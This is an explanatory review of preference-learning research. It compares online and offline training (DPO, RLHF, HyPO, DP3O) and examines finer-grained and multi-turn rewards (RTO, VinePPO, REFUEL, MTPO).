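Tang and colleagues' online policies beat their offline ones, although both kinds of training started from the same labelled comparisons. Online training added new responses but no new judgements from the gold model that stood in for people.

The benefit of sampling is puzzling because processing a dataset cannot increase the information it holds about its source, a basic result of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Training a reward model processes the human comparisons, so it may lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Scoring new responses with that model cannot add any either.

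### When the two routes lead to the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions, training a reward model first leads to the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. Any policy defines a reward through the log-probability it gives each response. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the rewards defined this way by the available policies. Fitting a policy directly gives some best policy $\hat\pi$. Fitting a reward model minimises the same loss over the same functions, so it gives $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.

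The second stage then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. In the simplest version of the theorem, a bonus for entropy $H(\pi)$ replaces the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat r(y) + H(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big(\log\hat\pi(y) - \log\pi(y)\big) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, the policy that direct fitting already found. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

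The proof assumes that both stages reach their exact optimum, that reward models and policies can express the same functions, and that there is no reference model. A second theorem includes the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same solution, under the additional assumption that the network can represent the best of all possible policies.

### A gap that remains after careful matching

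Swamy and colleagues then tried to meet these conditions with Pythia models on Reddit summaries. They used DPO's loss and the same hyperparameters for online and offline training. They started the reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, added one linear layer to produce a score, and trained it on the same comparisons. Each online run was one round of iterative DPO, in which they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy on the best and worst.

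With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10–12 points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when both methods had only a fraction of the comparisons. Both runs took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

One of several explanations Swamy and colleagues considered is that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves, as Tang's team concluded. Swamy's team objects that, given a reward model, one could in theory calculate the optimal policy without sampling. But that calculation has to account for every possible response, so samples may still be useful to a learner that can't do it.

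Redundant samples might also make optimisation easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. To test this, the team nearly tripled the online training data by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, but the win rate hardly changed. This is evidence that adding ever more redundant samples doesn't help, though the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

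Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training on top of offline DPO still helped, which counts against this explanation. But online training from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO, which suggests that much of the original gap was due to the source of the stored responses. The switch from human labellers to GPT-4o may also have contributed.

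Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The team compared an ordinary reward model with one defined by a policy's log-probabilities and with DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary model was the most accurate and DPO's the least, even on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. They ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses can't be the root cause if the difference already exists on familiar ones.

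### Is judging simpler to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response well takes a simpler function than writing a good one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must choose the right turn at every junction.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, spell out the extra burden for a language model. The reward model needs to score only the finished response. The optimal policy must multiply the reference probability of each token by a factor that depends on everything that could follow:

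$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest of response}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose labellers prefer correct answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reference model is right 60% of the time if it begins by working through the problem, and 20% of the time if it begins with a guess. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factors for these two openings are 4.8 and 2.3, so the optimal policy roughly doubles the odds of working through the problem. To find this ratio, DPO has to learn how often the reference model reaches a correct answer from each opening, which the reward model doesn't need to learn.

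If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will become a good approximation with less data than a directly trained policy. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the bias towards simple rewards comes from the learner. The bias helps if people's preferences really are simple. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline fitting would match RLHF if it were restricted to the same policies, but the only practical way they know to do this is to train a reward model and optimise it.

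Shi and colleagues prove a version of the statistical claim. In their task, a response has two tokens, and the reward depends on only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$, but DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The result requires a fitting method designed to find a few important features, and it assumes that the second token's contribution to the reward is already known. Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons and found that reward models were more data-efficient than DPO's implicit rewards.

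DPO can also outperform RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model cannot represent people's preferences. In their small experiments, DPO did better than RLHF when they froze most of the reward model's layers.

### Tasks built to remove the gap

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as models the same size as the policy, and that larger models did no better. They then designed two tasks in which judging should be as hard as writing.

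The first task was to write two-word summaries, which required almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of online training raised the offline DPO policy's win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging a summary would require knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training did not help on this task either, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

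Both results fit the prediction, but they could also have other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them. In the ROUGE-L task, the post alone doesn't determine the reference summary, so a reward model may score new samples poorly when the reference is unseen, even if sampling generally helps. The stored pairs in that task also came from the policy's own samples, which removes another difference between online and offline training.

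### A policy can judge without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model's implicit reward can distinguish good responses from bad ones without the model learning to write good ones. DPO's implicit reward is therefore not less accurate simply because the model has to learn both skills. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$, a model that starts out getting the right answer once in a million attempts could still get it no more than about three times in a million.

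One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce a single valid route. An ordinary reward model identified the valid route in 98.0% of pairs.

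Razin and colleagues instead blame implicit rewards' dependence on the exact wording of responses. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and raising it for one phrasing can lower it for another. The researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Ordinary reward models were 100% accurate and implicit ones about 2%. With realistic preference data, implicit rewards also did worse on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code.

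These findings undermine one piece of Swamy's evidence, since sensitivity to wording could explain the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. They don't refute the broader claim that good writing takes more data to learn. If anything, a policy that judges routes almost perfectly but can't find one shows how little offline classification may teach a model about writing. Tang's finding that better classifiers did not write better responses also supports this.

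The two-word task is some evidence that wording is not the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that implicit rewards fail on unseen tokens even when responses are one token long. Shortening the responses should therefore not remove the problem, yet the online advantage nearly vanished on this task. But many of the test summaries may have used words that appeared in training, which the proof does not cover.

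### Samples that nobody scores

The coverage explanation concerns the KL penalty, not the reward. *Global coverage* means that no policy the network can represent makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO and IPO need global coverage, while RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded.

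The counterexample for DPO resembles Gheshlaghi Azar's in that probability moves to a third response outside the data, but here the reference model never produces that response. If DPO's implicit reward is even slightly too low on the other two, the third gets the remaining probability and the KL divergence is infinite. A language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence is finite but can still be large. For example, moving 10% of the probability to a response that the reference model writes with probability $e^{-200}$ raises the KL divergence to about 20.

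In RLHF, the online penalty prevents this. If scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can gain at most $2R$ in expected reward. The optimal policy's penalty can't exceed that gain, so its divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses, RLHF's shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and DPO's to $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be huge, because the divergence is only an average. The theorem therefore shows that the methods differ, but not how much the difference matters for a particular model.

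The paper turns this idea into Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies DPO's loss to stored pairs and calculates a KL penalty from fresh samples. HyPO has no reward model, so it never scores the samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both results were still below PPO's.

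HyPO is the clearest evidence that sampling can help without adding information about preferences, because it uses samples only to track where the policy has moved. Swamy and colleagues argue that this can't be the full explanation, since HyPO doesn't close the gap between offline and online training, and their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. The first objection is sound, but the second is weaker because the same regulariser controls the policy better when DPO trains on the policy's own responses.

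### Good responses that the model rarely writes

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of sampling depends on how often the reference model already writes the best responses. Imitating good stored responses can be enough if it writes them often. If it rarely does, sampling helps the policy move towards them in stages, because each round makes somewhat better responses common enough to sample, and the reward model then ranks those. The samples can therefore be useful long before any of them is very good.

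Lowering the probability of bad responses also helps. Imitation raises the probability of all good responses, which shifts probability slowly when there are many. Methods that also lower the probability of bad responses tend to concentrate quickly on a subset of good ones. Tajwar and colleagues call this *mode-seeking* and find that its benefits add to those of sampling. Mode-seeking can't explain Swamy's gap, because both methods compared there used DPO, which lowers the probability of bad responses. But it may explain part of the difference in studies that compare DPO with imitation.

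This account fits well with the coverage argument and with Swamy's simple reward models. The stored comparisons may be enough to train a reward model that accurately scores a kind of response the dataset barely contains, and sampling can then produce such responses for the policy to learn from. This depends on the reward model being right about those responses, and over-optimisation shows that its scores are not always reliable.

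### An explicit reward model without new samples

If the reward model is the decisive ingredient, offline training should improve once it has one. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) tests this with a method called DP3O. It first trains an explicit preference model on the stored comparisons. It then trains the policy on the same pairs, but replaces DPO's certain label with a probability,

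$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's estimate that the labelled winner is better. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, the policy learns to favour the winner with probability 0.70 instead of 1. This also removes DPO's incentive to widen the gap between two responses without limit.

The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dialogues. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences. The table shows win rates averaged over two baselines and includes runs where the researchers flipped some labels at random.

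| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closes half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The paper calls DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, which is generous because DP3O is still 4.7 points behind. However, DP3O took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. The probabilities worked less well when they came from an implicit reward than from an explicit one, so softer labels are not the only reason for the gain.

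Sampling makes the policy follow the reward model more closely, whether or not the reward model is right. The bottom rows show the effect when the reward model is bad. Iterative DPO uses the reward model to label new responses and treats those labels as certain, so errors build up over the rounds. At 45% noise, its win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third.

Another test bears on the central assumption of Swamy's theorem, that the implicit and explicit models can express the same functions. The two models shared a training procedure and everything except the last layer, but the implicit model could memorise randomly flipped labels while the explicit model stayed at chance, so they did not behave as if the assumption held. Swamy's matched models also differ only in the last layer, so the assumption probably fails in those experiments too. The result is consistent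 with both simpler rewards and sensitivity to wording, since a model that can memorise individual phrasings can fit the labels while learning less about what makes a response good.

### Can stored responses match fresh ones?

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, argue that the distinction between online and offline data is incidental. They start from prospect theory, in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. A common formula for the perceived value of a probability $a$ is

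$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, people perceive a 20% chance of the best outcome as 26%. Liu and colleagues propose that training data should follow the distribution that people perceive the model to have. The policy's own samples are usually closer to that distribution than stored responses are. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a sampling rule that imitates this distortion of probabilities.

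Their method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every few steps, it resets the reference model to the policy from the previous step. It also clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions, using stored responses from other models. Ordinary online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training. Offline GRPO with the changes ran more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

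With these changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards matched online GRPO's test accuracy of 59.3% while sampling new responses only 1/64 as often as usual.

This is strong evidence that stored responses can be good enough, but not that human perception is the reason. Nobody measured how people perceive the model's probabilities, and it is unclear why perception should matter for checking mathematical answers. Most of the improvement came from resetting the reference model, which lets a policy move further in small steps regardless of how people perceive probabilities. A moving reference may also explain part of the online advantage in Lanchantin's experiments.

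The stored responses also had to be reasonably likely under the starting model, since results were much worse with the least likely quarter of the data. This requirement is a mild form of coverage, and it agrees with Tang's finding that pairs close to the starting policy make the best offline data.

### Which explanations conflict?

Sampling helps HyPO, which has no reward model, and DP3O gains from a reward model without sampling. Neither sampling nor a reward model closes the gap alone, so the gap probably has at least two causes. These results are consistent with explanations based on coverage, gradual movement towards rare responses and more accurate explicit rewards.

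*Humanline* conflicts less with the preference-distillation result than their conclusions suggest. In its instruction-following experiments, the same reward model labelled both the stored and the fresh responses, so they test where responses should come from but do not test whether an explicit reward model is better than an implicit one. Lanchantin's chat experiments also used one reward model throughout, and offline DPO still did much worse than online DPO, so an explicit reward model is not enough by itself. It is not known whether *Humanline*'s two changes would have closed that gap.

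Researchers disagree about why explicit reward models judge better. Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to the complexity of writing, and Razin and colleagues to sensitivity to wording. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is in tension with the result on their own narrow dataset. If a simple reward model were the main benefit, online training from the fine-tuned model should have beaten offline DPO there, but it did not.

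One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A large gold reward model would stand in for people, as in Tang's work, and label a single set of comparisons. Researchers would then vary three things independently:

- The responses could come from the dataset, the starting model or the current policy.
- The labels could come from an explicit reward model or from DPO's implicit reward, each trained on that one set of comparisons.
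- The reference model could stay fixed or move with the policy.

Every run would use the same loss and number of updates, and the researchers would compare gold scores at equal KL divergence. If the implicit reward worked as well as the explicit one on fresh samples, the benefit of sampling would come mainly from the source of the responses. If explicit labels on stored responses closed the gap, the benefit would come mainly from the reward model. If moving the reference model closed the gap, much of the apparent benefit would come from a looser constraint.

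An experiment to separate Swamy's explanation from Razin's would need to vary the length of responses and the novelty of their wording independently. If writing a response is harder than judging one, the gap should grow with the number of choices in a response that depend on each other, even when all the words are familiar. If unfamiliar wording is the problem, short responses with new words should produce a large gap, and adding paraphrases to the offline data should shrink it.

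## When is one reward per response too coarse?

RLOO, GRPO and DPO all learn from scores or comparisons of whole responses. Whether this is too coarse depends on whether anything other than the model adds text between its choices. Within a response, only the model adds text. Finer rewards can speed up learning there, but they don't change the best policy if they add up to the same total. Across the turns of a conversation, a user or a tool adds text that the model doesn't control. Scoring each response on its own can then favour the wrong behaviour, however much data is used.

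### The token rewards inside a DPO model

DPO treats a response as one action, but its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what each term of that sum means. In the usual case of a single reward at the end, define the outlook before token $t$ as

$$V^*_t = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest of response}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

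This is a kind of average of the rewards that may follow, weighted towards the high ones. After the last token, the outlook is simply the reward $r(x,y)$. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t.$$

Each token's log-ratio therefore measures how much that token improved the outlook. Adding the log-ratios along a response cancels the intermediate outlooks and leaves $r(x,y) - V^*_1$. Because $V^*_1$ depends only on the prompt, it drops out when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO's loss is thus the same whether one derives it from whole responses or from tokens.

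In the earlier example of a question with a right answer, the reference model is right 60% of the time if it works through the problem and 20% of the time if it begins with a guess. Suppose it chooses each opening half the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.5$. The outlook is 0.63 at the start, 0.79 after the model begins working through the problem and 0.41 after it guesses, so the openings receive about +0.15 and −0.22 respectively. A correct ending receives a further 0.21 after careful working but 0.59 after a guess, because it was less expected then.

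Comparisons between whole responses can't show which token a labeller liked. A reward of 1 for the first token and 0 for the second predicts the same choices as the reverse. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any set of token rewards can be rewritten in DPO's form without changing the predicted preferences or the optimal policy. But the link between log-ratios and outlooks is exact only at the optimum. During training, the loss depends only on the totals for stored responses, so how well a DPO model assigns credit to individual tokens in practice depends on how it generalises.

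There is little evidence on whether the implicit reward reliably identifies which words in a response are wrong. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward was lower for the altered words and about the same elsewhere. This example is encouraging, but they did not measure how often this happens.

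### Giving the token rewards to PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use these log-ratios as rewards. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), has three steps:

1. Train a model with DPO on stored comparisons.
2. Sample responses from the policy and give each token a reward of $\beta_1 \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus its share of the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives a score from an ordinary reward model.
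3. Update the policy with PPO.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, then moved the same token rewards to the end of each sentence or to the end of the response. The table gives percentage win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard (adjusted for style).

| Rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RTO, at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
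| RTO's rewards, at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| At every token, with the reward model's score as the total | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |

The first three rows have equal totals, so the gains come from the timing of the rewards. In the fourth row, the team subtracted the DPO rewards from the last token, so that each response's total, apart from the KL penalty, was just the reward model's score. This version did about as well as RTO. Including DPO's score for the whole response therefore adds little, and the benefit comes from spreading the reward across tokens.

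The DPO model is probably acting as a ready-made critic. In the fourth row, the return from token $t$ is the final score minus the DPO rewards already given. If those rewards were exact, they would add up to the change in expected final score so far, and subtracting them would have the same effect as subtracting a critic's prediction. PPO already has a critic, but its usual settings pass very little of a final reward directly to early tokens. Rewards at every token would fix this. The comparison doesn't include RLOO or GRPO, which avoid the problem in other ways, so it doesn't show that token rewards beat a well-chosen method with one reward per response.

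Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that gets only whole-response scores may need to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With token rewards it needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ tries, where $\xi$ is small if an expert model gives its most likely response a high probability. For ten tokens, six positions and $\xi = 2$, that is a thousand tries instead of a million. However, the token rewards in the theorem are the expert's log-probabilities, which already reflect how each choice will turn out. The learner without them also starts with no information about which responses are good, whereas RLHF starts from a model that writes good responses fairly often. In practice, RTO matched PPO's result with about an eighth of the data, which is a smaller gain than in the theoretical example but still a large one.

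### Is a token too small?

A token can be a fragment such as "Brit" or "cod", whose worth depends on letters that haven't appeared yet, but a reward model that reads from left to right still has to score it. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore reward short segments of text instead of individual tokens. They start a new segment wherever the fine-tuned model's prediction has high entropy, meaning it is unsure what comes next, because tokens in the middle of a phrase are usually easy to predict.

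The reward model learns to score each segment without segment-level labels. Training adjusts it until a response's average segment score predicts which response labellers preferred. During PPO, each segment's reward is divided equally among its tokens. The table compares reward models trained to score whole responses, tokens or segments. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

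| Starting model | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 27.1 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 27.2 | 31.1 / 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini, fine-tuned | 19.4 / 19.5 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 26.2 / 28.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 21.2 / 18.7 | 23.8 / 26.0 | 25.1 / 30.4 |

Segment rewards do best throughout. Yin and colleagues also conclude that dividing a response more finely does not always help, but their evidence for this comes only from Phi3-mini Instruct. Compared with one reward per response, token rewards lowered that model's Arena-Hard score by 4 points, while sentence rewards lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.5 points and raised its Arena-Hard score by the same amount. On the other two models, token rewards clearly beat one reward per response on both measures. Phi3-mini Instruct may have behaved differently because it had already been through preference training.

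Two further tests on Phi3-mini show that finer rewards can easily make a model worse. When the team used an ordinary reward model to score segments, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from the untrained model's 18.9% to 14.4%, and responses shrank to less than half their original length. The reward model scored segments poorly because it had learned to judge finished responses. Yuan and colleagues found that such models make bad critics for the same reason.

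The other test concerned scaling. The average and spread of segment scores differ between the start and end of a response, so the team standardised each score according to its position. Without any standardisation, the segment method scored only 19.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.1% for one reward per response. Much of the segment method's advantage therefore depends on a step that a single final reward doesn't need.

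### Measuring credit with extra samples

A more direct way to tell whether a step helped is to have the model finish the solution several times from that point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's critic with this procedure. It splits a solution into reasoning steps, samples nine continuations from the start of each step, and uses their average reward as the value of that point. If three of the nine continuations from before a step succeed and eight of the nine from after it succeed, every token in that step gets an advantage of 5/9, or 0.56. The policy doesn't train on these continuations.

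These estimates are noisy. When the true chance of success is one half, an average of nine samples has a standard error of 0.17. But they are unbiased and always describe the current policy, whereas a critic has to keep relearning as the policy changes.

The tests used mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and two models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the small model and two thirds on the large one, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer updates, respectively.

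Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested what PPO's critic had learned. They estimated true values from 256 continuations, then used the critic to choose among five possible next steps. For most of training, its choice was the best step only slightly more often than chance. Yet the critic explained 70–90% of the variation in returns, which is good by the standard measure. This looks like value flattening again, since most returns can be predicted from how easy the problem is. In the team's sample of solutions, most steps barely changed the chance of success.

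The method does not require a checkable answer, since a reward model could score the continuations. But the large gains on mathematics may not carry over to chat, because a chat response has few steps that decide whether it succeeds, and a reward model's errors would enter every estimate.

### When the user answers back

Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. The model can guess what the user meant, which ends the conversation with a response worth 0.5, or it can ask a clarifying question. The question on its own scores only 0.3 because it doesn't yet help the user, but the user's reply lets the model give an answer worth 0.9.

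| First response | Its own score | Score of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One-step training uses the first column and favours guessing, while training on the whole conversation uses the second and favours asking. If the reference model does each half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy asks 12% of the time under one-step training and 98% under whole-conversation training. Better credit assignment within the first response can't close this gap, because the one-step reward scores that response rather than the whole conversation.

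Adding up the scores of all the turns would be a poor remedy because each extra question would raise the total. Asking one question before answering would earn 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and asking three would earn 1.8. The reward has to measure how the conversation turned out, perhaps with a penalty for taking up the user's time.

The value of asking a question also depends on how well the model uses the reply. If it uses the reply badly and its answer is worth only 0.4, training on the whole conversation favours guessing too. The model then asks less often and gets less practice at using replies, so it may never learn to use them well enough for asking to be worth 0.9.

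Labellers face the same difficulty. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a labeller who sees only two possible responses, a question to the user and a direct answer, can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on how the user replies and what the model says next. Likewise, a seller's high opening price may look unreasonable until the negotiation ends.

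*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One model wrote code at once, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Another model first asked which options the user preferred, and its final code passed every test. A judge model that rated the first responses for helpfulness scored the premature code higher. When the score included simulated later turns, the question scored much higher than the code.

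### Learning from someone else's conversations

The usual way to apply RLHF to dialogue is to take a logged conversation, treat everything before the last response as the prompt, and train only that response. Even in online training, where the policy writes the last response itself, the earlier assistant turns come from another model, while in use the policy has to continue from its own. This mismatch is called covariate shift. For example, if the logged assistant always asked for a file's format and the new policy guesses it, then by the third turn the new policy may be dealing with the results of a wrong guess, a situation that never occurred in training.

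Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address both this problem and the short-sighted reward with a method called REFUEL:

1. Let the current policy hold a conversation with a simulated user, and pick one of its turns at random.
2. Go back to that turn and sample a second response.
3. Continue from each response to the end of the conversation, and score the two complete conversations.
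4. Update the policy with REBEL's regression, using the scores of the whole conversations in place of the scores of single responses.

The two conversations are identical before the chosen turn. The difference in their scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of how much better one response is than the other, given how the policy will continue, so REFUEL needs no critic.

In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model held conversations of up to five turns with a 70-billion-parameter Llama simulating the user, and a reward model scored the conversations. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the starting model on 500 test prompts. The methods in the first four rows below use the same kind of regression and fresh responses. They differ in where the earlier turns come from and in which turns they train the policy on.

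| Earlier turns | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Last only | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Policy's own | Last only | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Logged | Any | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Policy's own (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | – | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

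Each change adds about 2.7 points to the average, and the two together add 5.1. The sampling error at any one turn is about 2 points, so the pattern across turns is more convincing than any single difference. REFUEL loses some quality on the first turn but regains it later. It beats the much larger Llama model on the fourth and fifth turns, but not on average.

Gao and colleagues say that training on the policy's own earlier turns consistently beats training on logged ones, but their RLOO results are an exception. With RLOO, training on any turn of logged conversations averaged 50.2, while training on only the last turn of the policy's own conversations averaged 48.0. For RLOO, looking ahead to later turns mattered more than using the policy's own earlier turns as context.

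A second test used human-written questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, asked in a fixed order. REFUEL's win rate was 82.8%, compared with 79.6% for training on the last turn of logged conversations. The gap is smaller than in the simulated conversations, perhaps because the questions didn't depend on the model's replies.

### Comparing and simulating whole conversations

Shani and colleagues collect and train on preferences between complete conversations. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses a preference model to estimate how often one conversation would beat another, rather than turning the preferences into a reward. The policy learns to win against conversations from its current version. They prove that, in a simplified setting with exact updates, the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time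 (after allowing for a KL penalty).

In their main task, a model plays a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. Students differ in how they like to learn, and the teacher has to find out what each one prefers. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences and judged the results, without human feedback. The comparison included ordinary RLHF with a reward for each turn, where the judge was told to consider each response's effect on the rest of the conversation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the method named first.

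| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations against RLHF on single turns | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| MTPO against RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2 | 86.1 |
| MTPO against RLHF on single turns | 72.3 | 93–95 |

The range is given because the paper's two figures for that pair differ slightly. The MTPO runs used a variant that mixes the policy with the reference model. The first row is the fairest test of the coarser reward, since only the feedback changes. It shows a small advantage for the smaller model and a large one for the bigger model.

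Shani and colleagues also labelled single turns by playing out both options to the end of the conversation and comparing the results. With another language model as the judge, RLHF on whole conversations won 59% of comparisons against training on these labels. The team suggests that the labels go out of date because they reflect how the original policy would have continued.

Wu and colleagues keep the lookahead up to date by simulating it during training. For each response, a small GPT-4o model plays the user for the next few turns, and the response's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Because this reward includes the later turns, PPO or DPO can treat the response as a single action without ignoring what follows it.

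An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to help simulated users with documents, code and mathematics. The table includes the same model instructed to ask questions when needed.

| Model | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Code passing tests (%) | Mathematics correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| With instruction to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
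| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5%, but from low starting scores. Online DPO gains 1.8 to 4 points over the instructed model. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

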